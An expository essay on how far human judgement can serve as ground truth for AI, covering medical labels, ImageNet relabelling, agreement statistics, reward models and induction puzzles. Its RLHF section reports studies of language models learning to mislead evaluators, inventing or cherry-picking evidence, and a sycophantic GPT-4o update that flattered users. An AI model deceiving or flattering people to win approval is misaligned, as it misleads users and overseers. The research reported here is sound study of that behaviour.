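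The hospital then tried the tools on its own cases, and all five performed worse than hoped. When the managers looked for reasons, they began to question the labels, including their own. "There's no gold standard," one said, adding that nobody knew whether the radiologist was right either.

The doubt differed between tools. A radiologist estimates bone age by finding the closest match to a child's X-ray in an atlas, and hospitals use different atlases. Two radiologists who give different ages may therefore both have followed an accepted method, and further tests would do little to settle which age is right. Whether a patient has breast cancer is a matter of fact that a biopsy or long-term follow-up can reveal. In the United States, radiologists miss up to 12 per cent of breast cancers at the first mammogram, according to research that Lebovitz and colleagues cite.

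The developers of the mammogram tool that Lebovitz and colleagues studied had used biopsy results as labels, and those of a breast ultrasound tool had used pathology or a physician's diagnosis at a one-year follow-up. The paper's abstract simplifies this by describing the labels behind all five tools as the work of experts. The hospital tested both tools mostly against the opinion of one radiologist, a weaker standard than the developers had used. Under that standard, a tool that caught a cancer the radiologist had missed would have been scored as wrong. One manager said that the model had been wrong in many cases and the radiologist in many others.

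The future of the two breast tools was unclear, while the hospital went on exploring the other three. One manager thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it. So the hospital didn't base its decisions only on how well each tool had agreed with its experts. The hospital often had no independent way to check how well the tools found disease, so the weak results don't show that they were bad at it.

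### When another standard overruled people

Sometimes researchers do have another standard. A study of arthritic knees found one by asking the patients.

Radiologists commonly grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which comes from decades-old research on white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, and most of the difference remains even among patients with the same grade. The additional pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or the grade may leave out a source of pain inside the knee.

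In 2021 researchers tested these explanations by changing the labels. They trained a network to predict, from the X-ray alone, the pain score that the patient had reported on a questionnaire, rather than the radiologist's grade. They trained it on data from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 others. In the test group, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced this gap by 9 per cent, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it by 43 per cent, to 6.1 points.

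The network predicted pain better than the grades did even among patients of the same race, which suggests it wasn't just working out race from the X-ray and guessing the pain from that. Its performance did depend on varied training examples. Networks trained on mixed groups of patients accounted for 4.9 times as much of the gap as the grades did, while one trained on an equally large set without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much.

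These results suggest that the X-rays contain signs of pain that the grades leave out. The radiologists may have graded every knee correctly by the scale's criteria, so the mistake was to treat the scale as a full measure of what hurts in a knee. Neither the network nor the grades predicted individual patients' pain well. The network explained 16 per cent of the variation in pain, against 10 per cent for the grades, and the researchers couldn't say which features of the knee it used.

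The researchers replaced radiologists' opinions about pain with reports from the patients who had it. These reports are human judgements too, but people have an unusual authority over their own pain. Wittgenstein even says that it makes no sense to doubt whether one is in pain. If he is right, a patient's sincere report comes close to settling the question, whereas a radiologist's opinion is only evidence. A questionnaire answer is less conclusive, because it also relies on memory and on how each patient uses the scale.

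The rules of a game determine who wins, whatever anyone thinks of the moves. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained one network to predict the moves of strong human players and another by having it play against itself, with a reward for winning. The first network was better at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training. Ranking the two by agreement with human players would therefore have put the weaker one first. A brain-like architecture that made a program choose the moves people choose would have helped only up to a point, because the program would also have made people's mistakes.

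In a recent case from mathematics, the experts who wrote the answers were wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours. The model submits a short program that returns an answer, which counts as either correct or incorrect.

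In May 2026, an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, and said that a thorough human review would follow. Epoch released the outcome on 12 June, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42 per cent of the original 350 and included 19 of the 50 hardest.

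When a stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, and one that repeats the experts' mistake is marked right. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the update while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The rise is consistent with the old version having rejected correct answers, but removing unsolvable problems would also raise scores.

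Both the original authors and the reviewers used human judgement in this correction, but only as evidence of the right answer. A mathematician who has made a slip can usually follow the objection, see the slip and withdraw the answer, so the reviewers' case didn't rest on outnumbering the original authors. When a reader pointed out that a formula in one of the public example problems made no sense, the problem's author agreed and thanked him. A reviewer who claimed that every reader had misread a clear handwritten 7 would have no comparable argument to show them.

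### Whether every standard is human in the end

People decided to measure pain, invented Go and wrote the FrontierMath problems. One could therefore object that human judgement defines what is correct in every case, and that the other standards only obscure this. Högberg and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that every ground truth is a human construction rather than an objective truth. Somebody always decides where to observe, which features to record, what the categories are and who assigns them.

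Researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74 per cent of the time. When they merged the types into 5 and trained a new model, it was right 92 per cent of the time. Which set of categories is better depends on what the people planning a rover landing need to tell apart. Neither set is the true one, and no measurement of Mars could settle the choice.

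But choosing a standard is different from applying it. Once the researchers had chosen their 14 types, they couldn't also choose whether a particular slope was bare rock or sand. The team in the knee study chose pain as the outcome because they cared about it, but they didn't choose the 43 per cent, and they would have had to report it if the network had accounted for no more of the gap than the grades did. In Freiesleben's example, someone has to decide whether mistaking a leopard for a cheetah is a smaller error than mistaking it for an elephant, but that decision doesn't determine whether the animal is a leopard.

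Another case that Högberg and colleagues describe depends on this difference. A project to catalogue new craters on Mars counted a crater as "fresh" only if there were images from before and after the impact. As a result, they write, some genuinely fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh". That criticism makes sense only if a crater's age doesn't depend on its label. People constructed the definition of "fresh" but not the date of the impact, so the label can be wrong.

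A newer test from Epoch AI separates choosing problems from checking proofs. It consists of 68 unsolved problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website about the collection, picked the problems that seemed to him the most difficult and interesting, and he required that a solution be worthy of a high-level journal. How interesting a problem is depends on what mathematicians care about, so a judgement like his at least partly determines it rather than just estimating it. Each problem then had to be translated into a formal language, and Epoch AI warns that the translations may still contain errors. A proof checker decides whether a submitted proof is valid, regardless of Bloom's opinion of it.

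People both choose the standard for politeness and apply it, with no separate check. The hospital's chest X-ray tool combined the two kinds of question. It sorted X-rays into normal and abnormal so that doctors could see urgent patients sooner, and its developers had classed an enlarged heart as abnormal. The managers changed that label to normal so that fewer patients moved up the queue, not because they had learned anything new about hearts. The hospital could decide who should go first, but not whether a given patient's heart was enlarged. The two radiologists whose readings served as the standard could both have been wrong about that.

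## How agreement with people is measured

A claim such as "the model agrees with people on 91 per cent of images" comes from comparing the model's answers with a stored list of labels. Whoever made the list had to choose which people to ask, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. These choices can change the percentage by several points even when the model stays the same.

### From answers to labels

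ImageNet's builders found its pictures by searching the internet for each class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) notes that online workers then checked one proposed label at a time rather than choosing among classes. Someone asked whether a picture of a feather boa shows a quill may say yes, but would probably pick "feather boa" if shown both names. Many pictures also show several things, and the stored label is then usually the one the builders searched for.

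Researchers usually test models on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, with one label per image. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's most confident answer matches the label.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the ImageNet validation set. They took candidate labels from the original list and from six models. If all the models gave the original label, the researchers kept it without asking anyone, so a mistake that the models shared with the label would have survived. That left 24,889 images. Five crowd workers answered yes, no or maybe to each candidate label for each image, with up to eight candidates shown at a time.

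The simplest way to merge five votes is to take the majority answer. Beyer and colleagues compared the majority answers with labels that computer-vision experts had given to 256 images. Of the labels that the majority accepted, 90.8 per cent matched the experts' labels, but the majority accepted only 71.8 per cent of all the labels the experts had given.

They got better results with Dawid and Skene's 1979 method. It starts from provisional answers, estimates how often each worker disagrees with them, gives more weight to workers who disagree least, then recalculates the answers and repeats. With two possible answers and independent mistakes, one worker who is right 90 per cent of the time outweighs five who are right 60 per cent of the time, because the one gives odds of 9 to 1 and the five together give odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. The method assumes that every question has one right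 answer, so it treats a worker who sincerely sees things differently as unreliable.

The new list had 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images because they had no label. A model's answer now counted as correct if it matched any of the image's labels.

### What relabelling found

Early progress on ImageNet's old labels mostly carried over to the new ones. Beyer and colleagues found that a one-point gain on the old labels went with a gain of about 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the models they compared, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

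The class "desktop computer" suggests why. Most of its images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would output "desktop computer" for 29.9 per cent of these images. Two of the stronger models output it for 71.1 per cent. They had apparently learned to predict which of several correct labels the collectors had searched for. This raises a model's measured agreement with the labels, but a person looking at the picture would have no reason to prefer that label.

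The best models had nevertheless become better than the old labels at predicting the new workers' answers. When a model's answer differed from the old label and the workers accepted only one of the two, they more often accepted the model's.

Later audits found more mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 6 per cent of the validation labels were wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, put the figure at about 12 per cent. They counted 4,150 images that show something from the 1,000 classes but not what the label names, and 1,886 that show nothing from any class, so no answer could be right.

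Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators themselves and could discuss hard cases with them. They first wanted a label for every visible object, but gave this up because some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The annotators then labelled only what stood out at first sight. In the final count, 33.3 per cent of images showed objects from more than one class, while earlier audits had put the share between 11.0 and 21.6 per cent. Much of that variation comes from different instructions, so the 12 per cent may not be definitive either.

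The new labels raised some scores much more than others. On the images with at least one valid label, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general model for text and images, rose from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent. The accuracy of EVA-02, which was trained on labelled images, rose only from 91.33 to 91.38 per cent. Volkov and colleagues conclude that models that rely less on labelled training images are more sensitive to the quality of the test labels. A model trained on ImageNet's own labels can gain points by reproducing their quirks, whereas GPT-5.4 lost points for describing the picture correctly in other terms. EVA-02 still leads by about 14 points, but the old labels overstated its lead by about five.

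### Correcting for chance

Before combining people's answers, researchers usually check how well those people agree. The percentage of answers that match can be misleading. If nearly every photograph shows a cat, two people who say "cat" for nearly every photograph without looking will agree on almost all of them.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now called Cohen's kappa:

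κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters gave each answer as often as they did but ignored the item. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two raters sort 100 photographs into "cat" and "not cat". Each says "cat" 90 times, and they agree on 90 photographs. By chance, both would say "cat" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the photographs and "not cat" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

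It is so low because the raters agreed on only 5 of the 15 photographs that at least one of them labeled "not cat". Both said "cat" 85 times, both said "not cat" 5 times, and they split on the other 10.

If each rater had said "cat" half the time, the same 90 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters, and a careful pair can get a low value when almost every item is a cat. Reporting both kappa and the percentage agreement is safer, though neither measures whether the raters are right. Error consistency is the same formula applied to whether two judges are right or wrong on the same items.

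### The human ceiling

Suppose 70 per cent of people say that a blurred animal is a deer and 30 per cent say it is a horse. If a model says "deer" with probability q, it matches a randomly chosen person with probability

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

This is highest when q is 1, so the model does best by always answering "deer", which matches 70 per cent of people. That percentage is the human ceiling for this image. The ceiling for a whole collection is the share of people who give the most popular answer to each item, averaged across items.

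If 70 per cent of people answer "deer" and the rest all give one other answer, two random people agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. A model that reproduces this split matches a random person equally often. If the model always answers "deer" instead, it matches 70 per cent of the time, so it agrees with people more than they agree with one another.

Merging people's votes into one label hides the limit on how well a model can agree with them. If the stored label is "deer", a model that says "deer" gets full marks, and the score doesn't show that nearly a third of people chose another label.

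Researchers have estimated the ceiling for THINGS, a collection of 1,854 kinds of everyday object. Hebart and colleagues showed people pictures of three objects and asked which was least like the other two. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for a knife, a table and a candelabra. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) reports that Hebart's group gathered 1.46 million responses from 5,301 online workers.

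There are 1.06 billion ways to choose three objects from 1,854, so the responses could cover only about one triplet in 700. A single response to a triplet doesn't show how many people would have answered differently. The researchers therefore picked 1,000 triplets at random and collected 25 responses to each. From these they estimated that no model could match more than 67.22 per cent of individual responses, give or take 1.04 points.

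Guessing gets 33.3 per cent, so a model that scores 50 per cent is about halfway between guessing and the ceiling, which is much better than the same mark on an ordinary exam. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the responses themselves and reached about 64 per cent, so it seems possible to get close to the ceiling. But their model works only for pictures in its training triplets.

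The collection has since grown to 4.7 million responses from 12,340 workers, according to *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*. More responses make the estimates more precise but don't raise the ceiling, because that depends on how much people disagree. The ceiling would change if the researchers asked other people or asked a narrower question, such as which object differs most in shape.

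### Training on the full spread of answers

A builder can train a model on all the votes instead of merging them. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, tried this with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. They paid 2,571 online workers to classify 200 images each. Every twentieth trial had an obvious answer, and the researchers excluded 14 workers who got too many of these wrong. That left 511,400 judgements of 10,000 images, or about 51 per image, which they named CIFAR10H.

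The researchers chose small images partly because people disagree about them. People make so few errors on sharp photographs of clearly different objects that learning anything from the spread of their answers would take many more responses.

The networks' objective was cross-entropy, which for one image is

−Σ p(c) ln m(c)

where p(c) is the share of people who chose class c and m(c) is the probability that the model gives it. Take an image that 70 per cent of people call a cat and 30 per cent a dog. A model that gives these same probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.61, and one that gives 99 per cent to cat and 1 per cent to dog has 1.39, which is worse. With the single label "cat", p is 1 for cat and 0 for everything else. The first model then has 0.36 and the second 0.01, so training would push towards near certainty. Top-1 accuracy is the same for both models.

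Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on 9,000 of the images at a time, once with single labels and once with the full spread of labels. Training on the spread raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent on 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent on a set of less similar images, which included zebras under "horse". It also lowered cross-entropy by 29 per cent on the first set and 38 per cent on the second. The networks trained on the spread were much less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right.

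The gain in accuracy is small and comes from 2019 networks trained on few images. The larger change was in how the models behaved when they were uncertain. The researchers also had to pay for about 51 answers per image.

### Whether disagreement is noise

The method of Dawid and Skene treats disagreement as noise around a right answer. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) disputed its assumption that each item has one correct interpretation. They argued that disagreement may come from an ambiguous sentence or overlapping categories, as well as from carelessness. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for cases where several answers are plausible, and argued that builders should account for it when collecting data and when training and testing models. Joshua Peterson gave a similar reason for the CIFAR-10 work in Beck's *To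 See Like a Human* (2021), where he said a perfect model "should be confused, because the world is confusing, intrinsically."

Some disagreement is carelessness, as when CIFAR-10 workers failed trials with obvious answers. In a case study that Volkov and colleagues describe, trained annotators looked again at difficult images where GPT-4o's answers had differed from theirs. In about half the cases, they accepted the model's answer, either in place of their own or in addition to it. Keeping the original answers as a record of human variation would have preserved some mistakes.

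Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate mistakes from real disagreement. They asked annotators whether one sentence follows from another and had them explain each answer. In a second round, the annotators judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense. If an annotator rejects every reason they gave for an answer, the answer was probably a mistake. If they stand by at least one reason, the disagreement is probably real.

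The meaning of the remaining disagreement depends on whether human judgement makes an answer correct or is only evidence that it is correct. If 70 per cent of people find a remark polite and 30 per cent find it rude, that split may be the most accurate answer available. But a tumour is either malignant or not, whatever radiologists think, so when 70 per cent of them call it malignant, their judgement is only evidence.

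Improving the question removes some disagreements between annotators. Volkov's annotators kept asking whether a toy gun counts as a toy or a gun, so the researchers added a tag for objects that are only toys or pictures of the thing named. An annotator could then label a toy gun as a gun and record that it wasn't a real one.

### Preferences and model judges

A request such as "explain inflation to a child" has no single right response to store. Developers of language models therefore show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, which gives each response a number r, so that

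P(first beats second) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the same squeezing function as in the digit network. This is the Bradley–Terry model. If 70 per cent of people prefer the first response, its reward should be higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if everyone wavered and chose the first response 70 per cent of the time, or if 70 per cent of people always preferred it and the rest always preferred the other. The reward model can't tell a close call from a divided public.

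Labellers often disagree about these comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the contractors who supplied the training comparisons for a version of GPT-3 agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Chance agreement would be 50 per cent if ties are ignored, so kappa is about 0.45, nearly the same as for the two cat raters.

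Because human comparisons are slow and costly, developers often have another model choose the better response. They justify this by measuring how often the model's choices match people's. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85 per cent of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81 per cent.

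GPT-4 could agree with the experts 85 per cent of the time without judging better than they do, by giving the majority's answer more regularly than any one person does. If two people agree 81 per cent of the time, the highest agreement any judge could reach with a person is between 81 and 89 per cent. It is near 81 if the disagreement is concentrated in a few comparisons, and near 89 if it is spread evenly over all of them.

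Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a stricter check in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test leaves out one human annotator at a time and compares that person and the model with the remaining annotators. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people, with an allowance for its lower cost. Because the test accounts for human disagreement, a builder doesn't have to pick an arbitrary percentage as good enough. But it still rewards a model for predicting the majority answer, even when the majority is wrong.

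Volkov and colleagues checked labels using images on which two models, GPT-5.4 and the image model SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. On ImageNet, that answer conflicted with the new labels in 2 to 5 per cent of cases, depending on the classes. In six other collections built on ImageNet's classes, it conflicted with the stored label in 5 to 15 per cent. The researchers attributed the excess to wrong labels. In the ImageNet-A collection, they estimated that at least 433 of the 3,541 images on which the models agreed had wrong labels.

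The estimate assumes that the two judges are as reliable on the other collections as on ImageNet. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, because its makers chose images that had fooled an earlier network. Another of the six collections consists of sketches, and Volkov and colleagues found that every model they tested did worse on drawings and toys. Some of the excess may therefore be the judges' mistakes. Volkov and colleagues also warn that if models label a test for other models, the test may measure how much the models resemble each other.

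### When approval becomes the target

In the measures described so far, researchers calculate agreement with people after training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgments during training. Developers train a language model to produce responses that earn a high reward from a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer. Any difference between what people approve of and what is correct then affects what the language model learns.

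Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured approval and correctness separately. In one task, a model read a story, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, using a passage that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. Readers without a time limit had determined the right answers to the story questions, and a full set of tests determined whether the programs worked.

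After RLHF, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for answers about stories, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points for programs, while correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, the evaluators' error rate on the stories rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance, and the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. In some of its arguments, the model invented evidence or used evidence from the story selectively.

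The reward for programs was designed to imitate how the students checked them. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the collection. This reward correlated more strongly with the students' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49). The students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another.

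In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the story task had been nearly impossible. Training used stories cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

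Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reward models, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts explained most of the programming result.

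In a reply printed with the critique in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team said that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Some real supervision does work this way, but the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction. The story experiment is therefore good evidence about training in which neither the model nor its judge can find out the truth, but weak evidence about cases where a model can get more approval by being right.

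A less artificial case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Users seemed to like the new model in trials, and OpenAI released it on that basis, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

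In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explained how a modest preference among labellers can become a strong tendency in the model. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The reward is r, and β measures how strongly training favours responses with higher reward.

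Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake 20 per cent of the time and corrects it 80 per cent of the time. If labellers prefer the endorsement in 73 per cent of comparisons, the endorsement's reward is higher by about 1. With β = 1, its share rises from 20 to 40 per cent, because its relative weight becomes 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54, against 0.8 for the correction. With β = 2 its share reaches 65 per cent, and with β = 5 it reaches 97 per cent, far above the 73 per cent of comparisons in which labellers preferred it. If labellers had preferred the correction, the same training would have reduced the endorsements.

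Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a user's error than to factual ones. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 responses that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the average reward was higher for going along. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made agreement with the user's error more common on the prompts where going along had the higher average reward, and less common on the rest.

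Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the response, because that person is more likely to share the mistake. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, while hired labellers usually rate responses to someone else's prompt.

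## Why examples alone leave new cases open

Suppose a learner receives only three facts about a handwritten character: whether it has a flat stroke at the top, whether its stem slants, and whether a bar crosses the stem. Three yes-or-no features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. A rule answers "7" or "not 7" for each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

Someone labels five of the inputs. The character with a top stroke and a slanting stem but no bar is labeled a 7, and the four characters with one feature or none are labeled as not 7s. Three inputs remain unlabeled: the barred 7, which has all three features; a crossed T, with a top stroke, an upright stem and a bar; and a slanting cross, with a slanting stem and a bar but no top stroke. Eight of the 256 rules fit all five labels.

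| A character is a 7 if it has | Barred 7 | Crossed T | Slanting cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| a top stroke and a slanting stem | 7 | not 7 | not 7 |
| a top stroke, a slanting stem and no bar | not 7 | not 7 | not 7 |
| a top stroke, and a slanting stem or a bar or both | 7 | 7 | not 7 |
| a slanting stem, and a top stroke or a bar or both | 7 | not 7 | 7 |
| at least two of the three features | 7 | 7 | 7 |
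| exactly two of the three features | not 7 | 7 | 7 |
| a top stroke and exactly one other feature | not 7 | 7 | not 7 |
| a slanting stem and exactly one other feature | not 7 | not 7 | 7 |

On each unlabelled input, four rules give "7" and four give "not 7". A sixth label would leave four rules, which would split evenly on each remaining input. A seventh would leave two rules, which would give different answers for the last input. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) state the general result in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n inputs, k possible answers and m labelled inputs, k^(n−m) rules fit the labels, and exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible answer to any unlabelled input.

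Most readers would probably choose the first rule in the table, but it fits the five labels no better than the other seven rules do. A learner can narrow the choice by ignoring most rules from the start. Valiant's learner for "and" concepts would consider only the first two rules in the table. These give the same answers for the crossed T and the slanting cross but different answers for the barred 7. The only 7 in the learner's examples had no bar, so it would keep "no bar" as a requirement and reject barred 7s. Readers would call that a mistake, although the learner's rule fits every example.

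Considering only a small family of rules still leaves new cases open, because there are many small families to choose from. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps round after 18 as a clock does after 12. In the examples, 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule "leave x unchanged" fits and sends 0 to 0, but the rule x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits and sends 0 to 9. The first rule belongs to the family a₁x + a₀ and the second to the family x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, each of which has 19 × 19 = 361 members. The second family looks contrived to a person, but the three examples give no reason to reject it.

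### From eight inputs to photographs

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky counts the possible rules for sorting 256-by-256-pixel black-and-white images into two groups. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. Each image can go in either group, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. A learner with no inductive bias would need a label for every image, because a label for one image would not help it classify any other.

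In his example, the training set has three smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The learner is later given new smiles, frowns and cats, along with some tiny smiley faces made of molecules. Two rules fit the training set and classify the new smiles, frowns and cats the same way, but only one groups the molecular faces with the smiles.

Bill Hibbard objected that a machine better than people at recognising expressions would never be fooled by molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky replied that telling two different images apart is trivial, but that the examples don't show which differences matter. In his view, when more than one rule fits the examples, the way the machine generalises determines which one it learns.

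More examples can narrow the choice, since one labelled molecular face would rule out one of the two groupings. But someone would have to think of including it, and Yudkowsky argues that people don't imagine most borderline cases in advance. His argument shows that fitting the examples can't guarantee the right rule, not that a learner will choose the wrong one.

### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman found a similar problem in everyday reasoning in the 1950s. *The New Riddle of Induction* (Chart, 1997) defines his invented word "grue" to mean either green and first observed before 1 January 2000, or blue and first observed on or after that date. When Chart wrote this, every emerald observed so far was both green and grue. People expected later emeralds to be green, but the same reasoning with "grue" would have led them to expect blue ones. Emeralds found since 2000 have been green, but choosing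 a later date brings the puzzle back.

Goodman argued that whether a word's definition must mention a date depends on which words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" does not show that the word is artificial. Let "bleen" mean blue if first observed before the date and green otherwise. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green".

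Goodman's example shows that a good prediction and a bad one can have the same logical form and fit the same evidence. It assumes that "green" and "grue" are both legitimate ways to describe emeralds, but nothing about how probable the two predictions are. It doesn't show that the predictions are equally reasonable, and Goodman didn't think they were. He favoured "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have often used it in past predictions, but not "grue". *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst, 2014) discusses this answer. W. V. Quine appealed instead to an innate sense of which things are alike. Both answers explain the preference for "green" by something about people, so a network that shared the preference would need to acquire the same basis for it or have a different one.

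Wittgenstein's *Investigations* gives an example closer to training. A pupil learns to continue a series by adding 2 and passes tests on numbers up to 1,000. Continuing past 1,000, he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008 and believes he is going on in the same way.

In 1982, Saul Kripke developed Wittgenstein's remarks into an argument about meaning, which is outlined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 the right answer rather than 5.

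An obvious reply is that she was already disposed to answer 125. One objection listed in *Meaning and Rule-Following* is that a person's dispositions cover only a finite number of cases, so they also fit some other function that departs from addition beyond those cases. If Kripke's argument works, no fact about a person determines a single rule that she is following. The argument assumes that meaning "plus" must settle the answers to unlimited sums, most of which nobody will ever do. Philosophers dispute both the argument and its attribution to Wittgenstein. *'Kripke's Near Miss' and Some Other Considerations On Rule Following* argues that Wittgenstein offered no such sceptical argument, and that a person's past mental life can make clear that she meant "plus".

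Measuring human agreement doesn't require settling this dispute, because a model has picked "the rule that people would pick" if its answers match theirs, whatever rule they were following.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned the counting argument into results about learning algorithms, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes-or-no features and are either tasty or not. If every possible labelling of the eight kinds of bowl has equal weight, every learning algorithm gets half of the unseen bowls wrong on average. Likewise, four of the eight rules for a 7 that fit the examples accept the barred 7 and four reject it, so a learner is right under half of them whichever it does. Even an algorithm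 that chose the candidate with the worst record would do equally well on average.

The No Free Lunch theorems count only errors on inputs outside the training set. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that he wanted to exclude the training examples because the ability to reproduce them is usually of no interest.

The even weighting is more controversial. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If every labelling is equally probable, the labels on the inputs already seen carry no information about the others, so all algorithms do equally badly. Wolpert had argued that anyone who claims that the real weighting favours their algorithm must justify that claim. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must also justify his own weighting, and that he hasn't done so.

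They defend a weaker conclusion that doesn't need any weighting. Every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Given our five labels, Valiant's learner does badly if readers accept barred 7s, while a learner that ignores bars does well. If readers reject barred 7s, the results are reversed. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, and whether the bias helps depends on the task.

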